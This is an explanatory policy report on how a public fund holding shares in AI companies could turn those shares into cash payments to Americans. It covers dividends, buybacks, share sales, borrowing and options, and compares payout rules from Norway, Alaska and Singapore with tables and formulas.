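Even if the government receives its stake as a gift, the public may have to put money in later. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's chip spending and quickly withdrew the remark, according to betterthanrandom. A government would find it harder to refuse a rescue if it owned part of the troubled company and had promised voters an income from it. A rescue the size of GM's would cost $49.5 billion, more than the $40 billion that the running example would pay out in a year.

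Anthropic has said it will commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund if its stockholders approve, and that the stake could grow with the company's valuation, according to KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Tesla's warrants did the reverse, disappearing as the company succeeded. A public benefit fund need not belong to the government or send money to Americans. If this one did both, paying out 5% of its value each year would come to about $11 a person, based on the roughly $76 billion that 5% of the shares outstanding was worth on the morning of 4 December.

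## Turning shares into cash

A fund that holds $800 billion of AI shares has no cash to send households until the companies pay dividends or the fund sells some shares or borrows against them. Dividends let the fund keep all its shares, but company boards decide how large they are. Selling raises whatever buyers will pay and leaves the fund with fewer shares. Borrowing also lets the fund keep its shares, but it must pay interest and could end up owing more than the shares are worth.

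### What the companies pay

Nvidia paid shareholders one cent a share each quarter until 2026, when it raised the dividend to 25 cents (Nvidia, 2026). Microsoft pays 98 cents a quarter, up from 91, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Sets $0.98 Quarterly Dividend for March 11 Payment* (2026). Alphabet and Meta started paying dividends in 2024. In 2025, Alphabet paid 21 cents a quarter and Meta paid 52.5 cents.

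The table below compares a year of these dividends with what the companies are worth. The four giants' values are round numbers for illustration, and the Alphabet and Meta dividends are from 2025. Anthropic's value is its shares outstanding multiplied by the share price on the morning of 4 December, and OpenAI's is from its March funding round.

| Company | Yearly dividend per share | Total paid in a year | Company value | Dividend yield |
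|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.00 | $24.2 billion | $5 trillion | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | $3.92 | $29.1 billion | $3 trillion | 1.0% |
| Alphabet | $0.84 | $10.2 billion | $4 trillion | 0.3% |
| Meta | $2.10 | $5.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | none | – | $1.5 trillion | 0% |
| OpenAI | none | – | $0.85 trillion | 0% |
| All six | | $68.8 billion | $15.9 trillion | 0.4% |

The yields change with share prices. If Microsoft were worth $4 trillion, for example, its yield would be 0.7%. The six companies are together worth almost exactly the $16 trillion used in the running example, and 0.5% slightly overstates their combined yield. At that rate, the $800 billion stake brings in $4 billion a year, or about $12 a person.

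Dividends can rise quickly, as Nvidia's did, but they would have to rise about tenfold to cover a 5% payout. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to October, a rate of about $261 billion a year. A 5% dividend on a $5 trillion company would take $250 billion of that. Few companies would agree to this during an investment boom. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Pays Out $6.8 Billion In Dividends*, compares one of Microsoft's quarterly dividends with $116 billion of AI capital spending.

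Anthropic told investors in its prospectus not to expect dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 and that it spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. That left $3.45 billion of free cash flow, the money a company could pay out without borrowing or selling shares. If Anthropic had paid out all of it at that rate for a full year, a 5% public stake would have received $345 million, or about $1 for each American. But Anthropic is likely to need the money, because it has signed $441 billion of computing contracts that it can't cancel and has begun buying some of its own chips.

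OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to publish a dividend policy, but its forecasts show no spare cash for a dividend. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). A July presentation to investors forecast that it would use $278 billion in total from 2026 to 2030. Revenue may triple to $105 billion next year, but until the company stops consuming cash, lenders or new shareholders would have to fund any dividend.

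S. 4825 rules out forced sales. If the fund relied on dividends alone, a 0.5% yield on $7 trillion would bring in $35 billion, or about $103 a person. To pay the promised $1,030, the commission that runs the fund would have to choose to sell shares.

### Buybacks

Large technology companies return more cash through buybacks than through dividends. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors who want to sell, then usually cancels those shares. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the three months to October, about $6 billion in dividends and $22 billion in buybacks. Its board has authorised another $227.3 billion in buybacks.

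An owner who doesn't sell receives no cash from a buyback, only a larger percentage of a company that now has less money. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $1 each, and the public owns five of them. The company spends $2 buying back two shares. The company is now worth $98, so the remaining 98 shares are still worth $1 each, and the public's five shares are 5.1% of the total. If the public then sells a tenth of a share, it collects 10 cents and owns 5% again, the same result as if the company had paid the $2 as a dividend.

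A fund can therefore treat buybacks as dividends by selling stock in proportion to its stake when a company buys back shares. A fund that owned 5% of Nvidia could have sold $1.1 billion of stock that quarter without its percentage falling. This works only if the total number of shares shrinks. If buybacks only offset stock awards to staff, every share the fund sells reduces its percentage. The fund may also not want to sell when a company does its largest buybacks.

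### What a 5% payout requires

With dividends of 0.5%, a fund that pays out 5% of its value has to raise the other 4.5% by selling shares. At the end of each year it holds 95.5% of the shares it had at the start:

**fraction of shares left after *n* years = 0.955ⁿ**

The fund has 63% of its original shares left after ten years and 40% after twenty. If buyers demanded a 10% discount, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to raise the same cash, leaving 60% after ten years.

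The payment can still grow, because it equals 5% of the remaining shares at their new price. Each year it changes by a factor of (1 + price growth) × 0.955, so it grows only if the share price rises by more than 4.7%. If the price rises 4.7% after inflation, the payment keeps its purchasing power. With inflation of 2.5%, a real rise of 2.2% keeps the dollar amount steady, but the payment buys less each year.

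In the running example's three growth paths, the total real return includes the 0.5% dividend, so the share price changes by −5.5%, 4.5% or 14.5% a year.

| Real return a year | Stake after ten years | Payment per person at the start | After ten years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | $287 billion | $118 | $42 | $15 |
| 5% | $784 billion | $118 | $115 | $113 |
| 15% | $1.96 trillion | $118 | $288 | $703 |

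The payment barely changes on the middle path because the fund pays out almost exactly what it earns. Two separate questions are whether 5% is a safe payout rate when returns vary from year to year and whether the fund should swap some AI shares for other investments.

The public's votes shrink along with its shares. A 5% stake becomes 3.2% of each company after ten years and 2% after twenty. If the companies also issue 3% more shares to other people each year, those figures fall to 2.3% and 1.1%. For a fund that small, losing votes hardly matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) suggests that a government could sell nonvoting shares without much difficulty. The company's nonvoting Class N stock generally turns into ordinary voting stock when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the buyer would have no reason to ask for a discount.

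The loss matters more under S. 4825, which is partly meant to give the public a say in how the companies behave. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors behind the bill's share tax, argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund's stake would be large enough for it to sell shares regularly "without diluting the public fund's influence over corporate governance". But selling 4.5% of its shares each year would reduce a 50% holding to 32% after ten years and 20% after twenty. The matching-share rule would slow the decline, leaving the fund with about 36% after ten years if companies issued 3% new shares a year to others. A 36% holder is usually still the most powerful owner, and the fund would keep its board seats, but it could no longer block a decision that all the other shareholders supported.

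### Finding buyers

The running example requires selling $36 billion of shares in its first year. The Sanders fund would have to sell $315 billion in its first year and a similar amount every year after that. That is more than three times the $93.5 billion of stock sold in Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest on record.

The market for shares in the biggest companies could handle this volume of sales. In 2025, investors traded very roughly $95 billion a day of shares in the eight publicly traded companies on the Congressional Research Service's list, or about $24 trillion over the year. Sales of $315 billion would be 1.3% of that total. The British government limited its sales to 15% of trading volume when it gradually sold its Lloyds Banking Group shares through the stock market.

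Governments have also sold large blocks of shares without a collapse in the price. The US Treasury sold 7.7 billion Citigroup shares for about $32 billion between April and December 2010, many of them through ordinary trading. In 2012 it sold about $46 billion of AIG shares in five offerings, the largest of which raised $20.7 billion. AIG itself bought about $13 billion of those shares, and Nvidia, which has a huge buyback programme, could similarly buy shares from a public fund. Selling $36 billion a year across several companies should therefore be manageable, since the Treasury sold more than that in AIG shares alone in 2012.

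Selling $315 billion of shares a year would be harder than the 2012 AIG sales. Those were about 0.35% of the value of the S&P 500 at the time, whereas $315 billion is about 0.5% of a $60 trillion index. The Treasury also finished selling AIG within two years, but the Sanders fund would have to keep selling indefinitely. Investors would know this and could wait for a lower price.

Trading volume can be a misleading guide to the effect of the fund's sales, because most trades only move shares and cash between investors who stay in the market. The fund would take cash out of the market and send it to households, which would spend much of it. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar withdrawn from the US stock market lowers its total value by about $5, because many large investors keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares and don't buy more when prices fall. On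 that estimate, $315 billion of sales would lower the market's value by about $1.6 trillion, or 2.6%, in the first year. Other economists think the effect is much smaller, and company buybacks, which totaled $942 billion for the S&P 500 in 2024, would offset some of it. Even if the sales lowered prices by only 1% a year, the fund would need growth of about 5.7% instead of 4.7%.

Shares in private companies would be the hardest to sell. Under S. 4825 the fund would own half of OpenAI, worth $426 billion at the March valuation, and would have to sell about $19 billion of it a year. OpenAI is currently struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, which it has already scaled back, and Dina writes that it has given investors more time. The fund would compete for the same buyers every year unless it sold more of its listed shares instead, which would make OpenAI a growing part of its remaining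 holdings.

### A fund that ends after ten years

In an opinion column for The Fulcrum, Steven Hill describes Sam Altman's plan as a "wasting trust", a fund that is spent until nothing is left. The Treasury would receive $800 billion of shares and sell them in an orderly way over ten years, after which the fund would close. Hill gives no source for the ten-year period, and the news reports of OpenAI's offer don't mention it, so this may not be what Altman has in mind. Selling the shares over a fixed period is still a reasonable alternative to a permanent fund.

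If the fund sells a tenth of its original shares each year and also pays out the dividends, the first payment is about $247 a person, about twice the $118 from the permanent fund. On the middle growth path, the payment rises to about $351 in the last year, after which payments end. The table compares the totals per person over ten years, in today's dollars.

| Real return a year | Ten-year sell-off: total paid | Permanent fund at 5%: total paid | Permanent fund at 5%: value left |
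|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | $1,900 | $770 | $840 |
| 5% | $2,970 | $1,170 | $2,310 |
| 15% | $4,770 | $1,820 | $5,750 |

The sell-off pays much more than the permanent fund in the first ten years on every path. If the shares do badly, the sell-off is also worth more overall, because most of the money is out of the shares before the worst of the fall. Counting the shares it still owns, the permanent fund is worth about $500 more a person on the middle path and about $2,800 more on the high path.

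Hill prefers a permanent fund and calls the ten-year version a temporary "Band-Aid". That criticism is fair if AI permanently reduces what people can earn. But a worker who loses a job in 2028 and needs two years to retrain would be better off with the ten-year fund's larger payments. Residents would also receive the money from a sell-off directly, whereas they would benefit from the value left in a permanent fund only if Congress later spent it on them. However, a fund that sold its shares during a decade of disappointing AI profits would have nothing left if the profits and job losses came in the following decade.

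The faster schedule would also put more stock on the market, with $80 billion of shares sold in the first year compared with $36 billion for the permanent fund. The $80 billion is close to the size of Anthropic's flotation.

### Borrowing and options

Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest two ways to raise money without selling the shares. The shares could support government borrowing, and the fund could create "profitable derivatives", which are contracts whose value depends on the shares' price. The professors don't estimate what either approach would cost.

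Rich shareholders often borrow this way. They pledge shares to a bank as security, spend the loan, and keep both their votes and any further rise in the price. They usually do this mainly to avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold. A government fund pays no such tax, so it would gain only if the shares returned more than the interest on the loan.

Instead of selling shares, the fund in the running example could borrow $36 billion a year at 2.5% interest after inflation and add the interest to the debt. After ten years it would owe about $403 billion. On the middle growth path, its shares would then be worth $1.24 trillion, leaving $839 billion after subtracting the debt. That is $55 billion more than if it had sold shares each year.

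On the −5% path, the shares would be worth $454 billion, and repaying the debt would take nearly all of it. By then, households would have received steady payments of about $39 billion a year. But private lenders usually set a limit on the debt, such as 50% of the value of the shares, and demand repayment if the debt exceeds it. The fund would pass the 50% limit after seven years and have to sell shares at a low price, which borrowing was supposed to avoid.

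Shares can quickly become worth less than a loan against them. If the Treasury had borrowed half the value of the government's Intel stake at its June record, it would have owed about $30.5 billion. By early November, the stake was worth $24.4 billion.

The Treasury could avoid these demands by borrowing in its own name. Its lenders rely on the government's power to tax, so it doesn't need to pledge shares and would probably pay less interest than the fund would. But ordinary government borrowing would then be funding the payments to households. Taxpayers would owe the money whether or not AI shares rose, and Congress could send out the same cheques without the government owning any shares.

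The simplest derivative for a fund like this is a call option, which the fund would sell for a fee. The option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If the fund sold one-year options to buy its whole $800 billion stake at 20% above today's price, and buyers paid 5% of the stake's value, it would raise $40 billion, enough to make the full yearly payment without selling any shares that day.

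If the shares fell or rose by less than 20%, the fund would keep the shares and the fee, but it would bear any fall in the price. If they rose 50%, the stake would be worth $1.2 trillion and the option holders would buy it for $960 billion. The fund would have given up $240 billion to collect $40 billion, and it would have to buy shares back at the higher price to stay invested. AI shares would be most useful as insurance against lost wages in the same years that their prices jump.

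## Setting a payout that can last

A fund has to set its annual payout whether it raises the cash from dividends, sales or borrowing. A fund that pays a percentage of its current value can never run out, because the payments shrink along with the fund, but they may dwindle. A payout rate can last if each person's payment typically keeps its purchasing power. By that test, 5% is near the top of what a diversified fund can afford and probably too high for a fund that holds only AI shares.

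### Four payout rules

In Norway, transfers from the fund to the budget must follow the fund's expected real return over time, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. The government put that return at 4% in 2001. It lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017 because two public commissions and the central bank expected lower returns, according to the ministry's *Increased equity share in the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017). On the day it announced the cut, the government also proposed taking more risk by raising the fund's target for shares from 62.5% to 70%.

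The 3% rate is a guide, and the government can spend more in a recession. After a large change in the fund's value, it spreads the change in spending over several years. The Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts spending at 2.6% of the fund in 2025 and 2.7% in 2026.

Alaska uses a percent-of-market-value rule, which pays out a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years. The law allows the legislature to draw 5% of the average over "the first five of the preceding six fiscal years" (FindLaw, *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income*). Because the average leaves out the latest year, legislators know the amount well before they write the budget. The rate started at 5.25%, according to Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018). When the fund is growing, the average lags behind its current value, so the draw is less than 5% of what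 the fund is worth. The draw for fiscal 2027 is $4.0 billion, about 4.4% of the fund's value in June 2026.

Singapore's constitution lets the government spend up to half of the expected long-term real return on its reserves, after subtracting what the state owes. The rest stays invested. If officials expected a 4% real return, the government could spend up to 2% of those net reserves.

S. 4825 sets the payout at a flat 5% of the fund's average value over a single year. The U.S. Senate summary doesn't mention averaging. Either way, most of any fall in share prices would show up in household payments within about a year.

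| Rule | Yearly rate | Value it applies to | Payout on $800 billion | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3%, as a guide | Latest value | $24 billion | $71 |
| Singapore | Half the expected real return | Assets minus debts | $20 billion, if the expected return is 5% | $59 |
| Alaska | 5% | Average of five earlier years | $40 billion | $118 |
| S. 4825 | 5% | Average of one year | $40 billion | $118 |

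The Asian and European rules pay about half as much because both governments want their funds to keep pace with inflation even if returns are lower than expected.

### How volatility lowers the lasting rate

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns. In about two years out of three, the return is within one standard deviation of the average. If shares return 7% a year on average after inflation and have 16% volatility, roughly that of a broad index, most yearly returns fall between −9% and 23%. With 45% volatility, roughly that of a single fast-growing technology company, most fall between −38% and 52%.

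Suppose the return alternates each year between the two ends of its range. In the index, $100 grows to $123 and then falls to $112, a gain of 5.8% a year. In the single company, $100 grows to $152 and then falls to $94, a loss of 2.9% a year. The average yearly return is 7% in both cases.

The gap comes from multiplication. A gain of *g* followed by an equal loss leaves (1 + *g*)(1 − *g*) = 1 − *g*², so two years cost *g*² and each year costs about half of that. For these alternating returns, *g*² is the variance, which is the volatility squared. The general approximation is:

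**typical compounded return ≈ average return − variance ÷ 2**

A fund's compound growth rate is roughly its average annual return minus half the variance. At 16% volatility the variance is 0.0256, so a 7% average return compounds at about 5.7% a year. At 45% volatility the variance is 0.2025, and the same average return compounds at about −3% a year.

"Typical" here means the median, so half of possible outcomes are better. With 45% volatility and no payouts, the median fund would be worth about half its starting value after 20 years. The average would be nearly four times the starting value because a few outcomes are enormous, but a country has only one fund and gets only one outcome.

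The $800 billion stake would be less volatile than a single company, because much of it is in large companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. Volatility of 25–30% is a reasonable guess, which would leave a typical return of 2.5–3.9%.

Funds and market histories usually report compounded returns, including Norway's 4.5% and the 6.6% for US shares since 1900, so subtracting the variance from these figures would count it twice. The 5% on the middle growth path is also a compounded return. At 30% volatility, AI shares would need an arithmetic average return of 9.5% a year to deliver it.

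To keep the payment per person constant, the fund also has to grow as fast as the population, which in the United States has recently meant about 0.5% a year. That gives:

**lasting payout rate ≈ average real return − variance ÷ 2 − population growth**

The payout for the broad index comes to 5.2%, or $122 a person from $800 billion. The payout for the group of AI companies comes to 2.0–3.4%, or $47–80 a person.

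Running costs reduce the rate further. Norway's costs take only 0.07 percentage points off its fund's return. Brad Keithley, who runs a group that campaigns on Alaska's budget, writes in *Thoughts on changing the POMV draw percentage* that Alaska's fund spends nearly $1 billion a year on managers and consultants, about 1% of its value. With costs as high as Alaska's, the index fund could afford to pay out only a little over 4%.

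The average return is the hardest number to estimate. In 2010, the managers of Norway's fund estimated that global shares would return 7% a year. Their chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said in August that the shares had returned 11% a year in dollars over the next 15 years. In *The Finance Speech*, Tangen (2026) called the fund's high returns "largely luck". A four-point error in the other direction would cancel most of a 5.2% payout rate, which is a good reason to set the rate well below the best estimate.

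### Swapping AI shares for a broad index

Shares with 45% volatility would have to average almost 16% a year to match the index's typical return. A fund that expects less can raise the payout rate it can sustain by selling some of those shares.

The fund doesn't need to sell all its AI shares. Suppose it keeps half its money in AI shares with 45% volatility, puts the other half in an index with 16% volatility, and rebalances every year. If the two have a correlation of 0.6, meaning that they often but not always move together, the mixture has a volatility of 28%. Its typical return is about 3%, compared with −3% for the AI shares alone and 5.7% for the index. Selling half the AI shares therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap in return between them and the index.

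Swapping AI shares for an index fund reduces the chance of a very large gain. If the $800 billion in AI shares earned 15% a year for ten years with no payouts, it would grow to $3.2 trillion. In an index fund earning 5.7% a year, it would reach $1.4 trillion, leaving the public about $5,400 a person worse off. If the AI shares instead lost 5% a year, they would be worth $480 billion, so the swap would gain up to $900 billion. The real gain would be smaller, since a decade that bad for AI companies would probably hurt the index too.

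Alaska's diversified fund averaged a real return of 5.30% over rolling five-year periods since 1998, while an S&P 500 index fund averaged 7.42%, by Keithley's calculation. Since 2013 the gap has been wider, at 6.08% against 10.89%. Part of the gap came from a bet against large technology companies. The Alaska Current (2023) reported that the fund's chief investment officer told the board the market had done "the exact opposite" of what the strategy depended on. Keithley's comparison favors the index because it ends after an exceptional run for American shares, and few managers would have known in 2013 to put more into them.

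A fund that moved into a US index would also remain heavily exposed to AI, because the eight large companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40% of the S&P 500. It would have to buy foreign shares, bonds and property to reduce its exposure much further.

The swap would also take away most of the fund's votes in the AI companies, which S. 4825 is partly meant to secure, and weaken the insurance that AI shares offer against lost wages.

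### Spending out of risky wealth

The median can stay steady even when there is a serious chance of a very bad result, so economists have proposed stricter tests. *Sustainable Spending and Portfolio Choice* (Campbell, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of sustainable spending. One is to spend only a fund's expected return. The other is to spend at a rate that leaves later generations with no lower expected welfare.

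Campbell and Martin, in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, analyse the welfare version. In their model, a society lives entirely off its wealth, which it divides between a safe asset and a risky one, and spends a constant fraction each year. They prove that the highest fraction that meets the test is the certainty-equivalent return, the guaranteed return that people would value as highly as the uncertain one they actually face. If all the wealth is in the risky asset and there are no sudden crashes, this comes to:

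**highest sustainable rate = average return − ½ × risk aversion × variance**

Risk aversion measures how much more a dollar matters to people when they have less to spend. Halving someone's spending doubles the value of an extra dollar to them at a risk aversion of 1 and quadruples it at 2. At 1, the formula is the same as the one for the typical compounded return.

In Campbell and Martin's main example, the safe return is 2%, the risky asset returns 10% on average, with 20% volatility, and risk aversion is 2. The highest sustainable rate is then 6%, halfway between the safe and risky returns. They prove that, if there are no crashes, the highest sustainable rate is always halfway between the safe return and the average return on the best mix of assets.

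The table applies three tests to shares with an average real return of 7%, before subtracting population growth.

| What must not fall | Broad index, 16% volatility | AI group, 30% volatility | Single AI company, 45% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the fund | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Typical value of the fund | 5.7% | 2.5% | −3.1% |
| Expected welfare, at a risk aversion of 2 | 4.4% | −2.0% | −13.3% |

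A negative figure means that even paying nothing would fail the test.

The welfare test is too harsh for a payment of about $118 a year. Campbell and Martin model a society with no other income, whereas most Americans would barely notice if such a payment halved. The test matters more if the payments become a large part of people's income, as some supporters of public stakes hope.

A sustainable fund still has to grow on average. In the 6% example, the other 4 percentage points stay invested. Risk accumulates over time, so later generations face a wider range of outcomes and need a higher average to be equally well off. Campbell and Martin also show that a growing population lowers the sustainable rate by the population's growth rate.

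Crashes also lower the sustainable payout rate. With a 9% average return, 15% volatility and a risk aversion of 2, the rate is 6.75%. If there is also a 2% chance each year of losing half the risky wealth, the best response is to move about 30% of the money into the safe asset, which gives a rate of 6.17%. If society has no safe asset, the rate is 5.75%.

Their other main result is that the sustainability test doesn't change how much risk a society should take. Without crashes, the best fraction of the fund to put in the risky asset is that asset's extra return over the safe one, divided by risk aversion times the variance of its return. With a 2% safe return, a 7% average return on shares and a risk aversion of 2, a fund choosing between safe bonds and the broad index would put 98% in the index and could pay out 4.4%, or $104 a person from the $800 billion. If the choice were between safe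 bonds and a single AI company, the fund would put only 12% in the company and could pay out 2.3%, or $54 a person.

These results assume that everyone knows the average return, and that the average return and the level of risk never change. Nobody knows the average return on AI shares, so a real fund should be more cautious than the formulas imply.

### What a crash does to an averaged payout

Basing payouts on a fund's average value over several years protects households from a sudden cut, but it also makes the fund pay out the largest share of its value just after a crash. Suppose a fund has been worth 100 for years, then falls to 40 and earns nothing afterwards. Its five-year average is still 88, so a rule that pays out 5% of the average pays 4.4 the next year, which is 11% of what is left.

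| Year after the crash | 5% of current value: payment | Fund left | 5% of five-year average: payment | Fund left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 38.0 | 4.4 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 36.1 | 3.8 | 31.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 3.1 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 32.6 | 2.4 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 31.0 | 1.6 | 24.8 |

After five years the averaged rule has paid out 15.2, against 9.0 for the flat rule, and the fund is a fifth smaller. Unless the government adds money, later payments will also be smaller, by about 5% in the sixth year and an eighth by the tenth. Alaska's version would react even later because it skips the latest year. It would pay the full 5.0 in the first year, or 12.5% of what was left in the fund.

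The same crash would cut the $800 billion stake to $320 billion. The averaged rule would then pay each person $104 in the first year, compared with $47 under a rule that pays 5% of the current value.

If prices recover within a year or two, averaging costs the fund little and spares households much disruption. It does the most damage in a long slump, and nobody can tell at the start how long a slump will last. A law could limit the harm by capping each payment at, say, 7% of the fund's current value, which would reduce the first payment in this example to 2.8.

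### Norway's test of an AI crash

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* models how much Norway's fund could lose in extreme events, based on its holdings at the end of 2025. In one of the four scenarios, an "AI correction", companies' spending on AI fails to raise productivity, so investors expect less growth and demand a higher return for owning shares. The losses spread because people feel poorer and lenders lend less. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates, which raises the price of bonds.

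In that scenario the fund's shares lose 53% and its property and other real assets lose 16%, while its bonds gain 10%. The whole fund falls by 35%, or 7,439 billion kroner (roughly $780 billion), which is nearly as much as the entire stake in the running example.

The 53% loss on shares is larger than the fund's present shares would suffer if past crises were repeated. In a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, they would lose 41%. The managers consider such extreme scenarios unlikely and give no probability for the one with the 53% loss. They made that scenario more severe than the previous year's version because AI investment had grown and the market had become more concentrated.

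A fund with only AI shares would be far less diversified than Norway's, so it would probably lose more than 53%, and it would have no bonds to limit the loss. Even a 53% loss would reduce the $800 billion to $376 billion and a 5% payout to $55 a person.

In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the Norwegian government planned to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund. After the AI correction, that would be 4.2% of the remaining fund, well above the 3% guide. In August, Tangen described a worse case, modelled on the Great Depression, in which shares lose 80%. The 3% guide would then allow only about 290 billion kroner a year. The difference between that and the planned spending is as much as Norway spends on defence and running its hospitals combined.

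Tangen worries most about a decade-long slump, when tax revenue falls, more people claim benefits and the government could overspend for years. Norway set up an earlier fund, the State Reserve Fund, in 1904 and put the money into British, French and German government bonds, which seemed as safe as anything available. The fund lost much of its value after the First World War broke out, and Norway closed it in 1925.

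The IMF warned in 2025 that Norway's rule could make public spending rise and fall with the market. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports a debate in Norway about adding a rule that limits spending directly. A US fund would be a far smaller part of the federal budget, but its payments to people would swing just as much.

### Alaska's conflicting laws

Alaska has a payout rule, a separate formula for its dividend and a limit on which money it can spend, and the three don't fit together. The state constitution bars spending the fund's principal. Earnings go into a separate account, the earnings reserve. Legislators can spend money from this account by a simple majority if the governor agrees, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund Corp board again warns*.

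The dividend formula is older than the 5% rule. It takes 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years, slightly more than one average year's income, and assigns half of that to dividends. It ignores unrealised gains. For more than three decades the state paid roughly the amount the formula produced.

Oil prices then collapsed, leaving the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so residents received $1,022 each instead of a little over $2,000. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. It held that the formula could not force the state to pay, because the constitution requires the legislature to approve spending every year and allows the governor to veto it.

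Alaska's legislature created the percent-of-market-value draw in 2018 to pay for both dividends and services, but it left the old dividend formula in the law. In 2026 that formula would have paid about $3,900 a person, according to *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026), and dividends would have used more than half of the year's $4 billion draw. Each resident received $1,200 instead, and the state kept the difference, about $1.8 billion, for its budget. Keithley calls this a tax that falls hardest on poorer families. Legislators who support lower dividends can answer that paying the formula amount would require new taxes or large cuts to services.

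The size of Alaska's draw depends on the market value of the whole fund, but the cash can come only from the earnings reserve. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reported that in June 2026 the reserve held $10.6 billion of realised earnings beyond the amount already set aside for the next draw. That $10.6 billion would cover fewer than three further draws if no new earnings came in.

The fund could therefore be near a record value and still be unable to pay. In 2023 its managers projected that the reserve would run out by summer 2027, according to The Alaska Current. Low returns had helped drain it. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* (2023) reported a return of 5.18% in the year to June 2023, against a target of 7.97%. Legislators had also drained the reserve by moving more money into the principal than the law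 normally required. The fund could refill the reserve by selling investments early to realise gains, but it would then be choosing what to sell based on its need for cash.

S. 4825 has a similar mismatch, because its payout would depend on the fund's market value but no distribution could force a sale.

Alaska's trustees proposed merging the two accounts more than 20 years ago. In KTOO's *Permanent Fund leaders again call to restructure fund as spendable cash dwindles* (2025), the state's legislative budget director, Alexei Painter, said a merger would reduce the risk of missing a draw "to zero". Several proposed constitutional amendments would combine the accounts and put the limit on the draw into the constitution. The 5% limit is now an ordinary law, which legislators could vote to ignore.

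Keithley objects that a merger would let the state make up for low earnings by spending principal that the constitution now protects. This is a serious concern if 5% is too high. Keithley cites figures from Callan, the fund's consultant, in which the fund's real return fell short of 5% in 14 of 31 rolling five-year periods and short of 4.5% in 11 of them.

A Senate bill would have lowered the rate to 4.5% by fiscal 2033. Keithley would rather pay the lower of 5% and the fund's actual five-year real return. This would protect the fund well, but after a crash like the one above, the five-year return would be negative and households would receive nothing. Keithley also notes that a lower draw would mostly reduce dividends, because legislators pay for services first. If the draw had been 4.5% in fiscal 2026 and spending on services had stayed the same, the dividend would have been less than half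 as large.

In 2021, a legislative working group suggested a compromise that would give half of each draw to residents and half to the budget. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who helped lead that group, now plans to push for a constitutional amendment on the fund, according to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026). The amendment would need approval from two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of voters. In the 2026 session, legislators introduced 15 bills about the corporation that runs the fund, and none passed, according to the *September 2 2026 APFC Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Packet* (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026).

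## Whether the payments could ever be large

If a fund holds a broad mix of shares and pays out roughly 4% a year, each person's payment should keep its purchasing power. At that rate, the $800 billion stake in the running example pays $32 billion a year, or $94 a person. Much larger payments would need a bigger stake, far more valuable companies or both. Part of any payment would also replace tax that the Treasury already collects.

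### What would count as large

The average US household has 2.6 people, and the median household income was about $84,000 in 2024. A payment of $94 a person would bring the average household about $240 a year, roughly one day's income at the median. Alaska's payment for 2026, $1,200 a person, would bring the same household about $3,070, or nearly two weeks' income. A payment of that size is a reasonable minimum for what most families would notice.

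Basic income proposals often start at $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year for each person. The average household would receive about $30,700 a year, or 37% of median household income. Few people could live on $12,000 a year with no other income. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts $15,000 a year slightly below the poverty line for a single person and at less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit. Larger households would do better relative to the poverty line, which rises by much less than $12,000 for each extra person. A family of four would receive $48,000, well above its poverty line of about $33,000.

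### Working backwards from the payment

Each $1,000 a person costs $340 billion a year. The fund needed to pay it is:

**assets needed = payment per person × population ÷ payout rate**

| Payment per person | Yearly cost | Assets needed at 4% | Company value needed with a 5% stake | With a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $340 billion | $8.5 trillion | $170 trillion | $17 trillion |
| $1,200 (Alaska, 2026) | $408 billion | $10.2 trillion | $204 trillion | $20.4 trillion |
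| $12,000 | $4.1 trillion | $102 trillion | $2,040 trillion | $204 trillion |
| $15,000 | $5.1 trillion | $128 trillion | $2,550 trillion | $255 trillion |

All the shares listed in the United States are worth perhaps $70 trillion, and American households' total wealth, including homes and pensions, is roughly $180 trillion. If the government owned all those shares, a 4% payout would come to about $8,200 a person. For a 5% stake to pay $12,000 a person at the same payout rate, the AI companies would have to be worth about 11 times as much as everything American households own.

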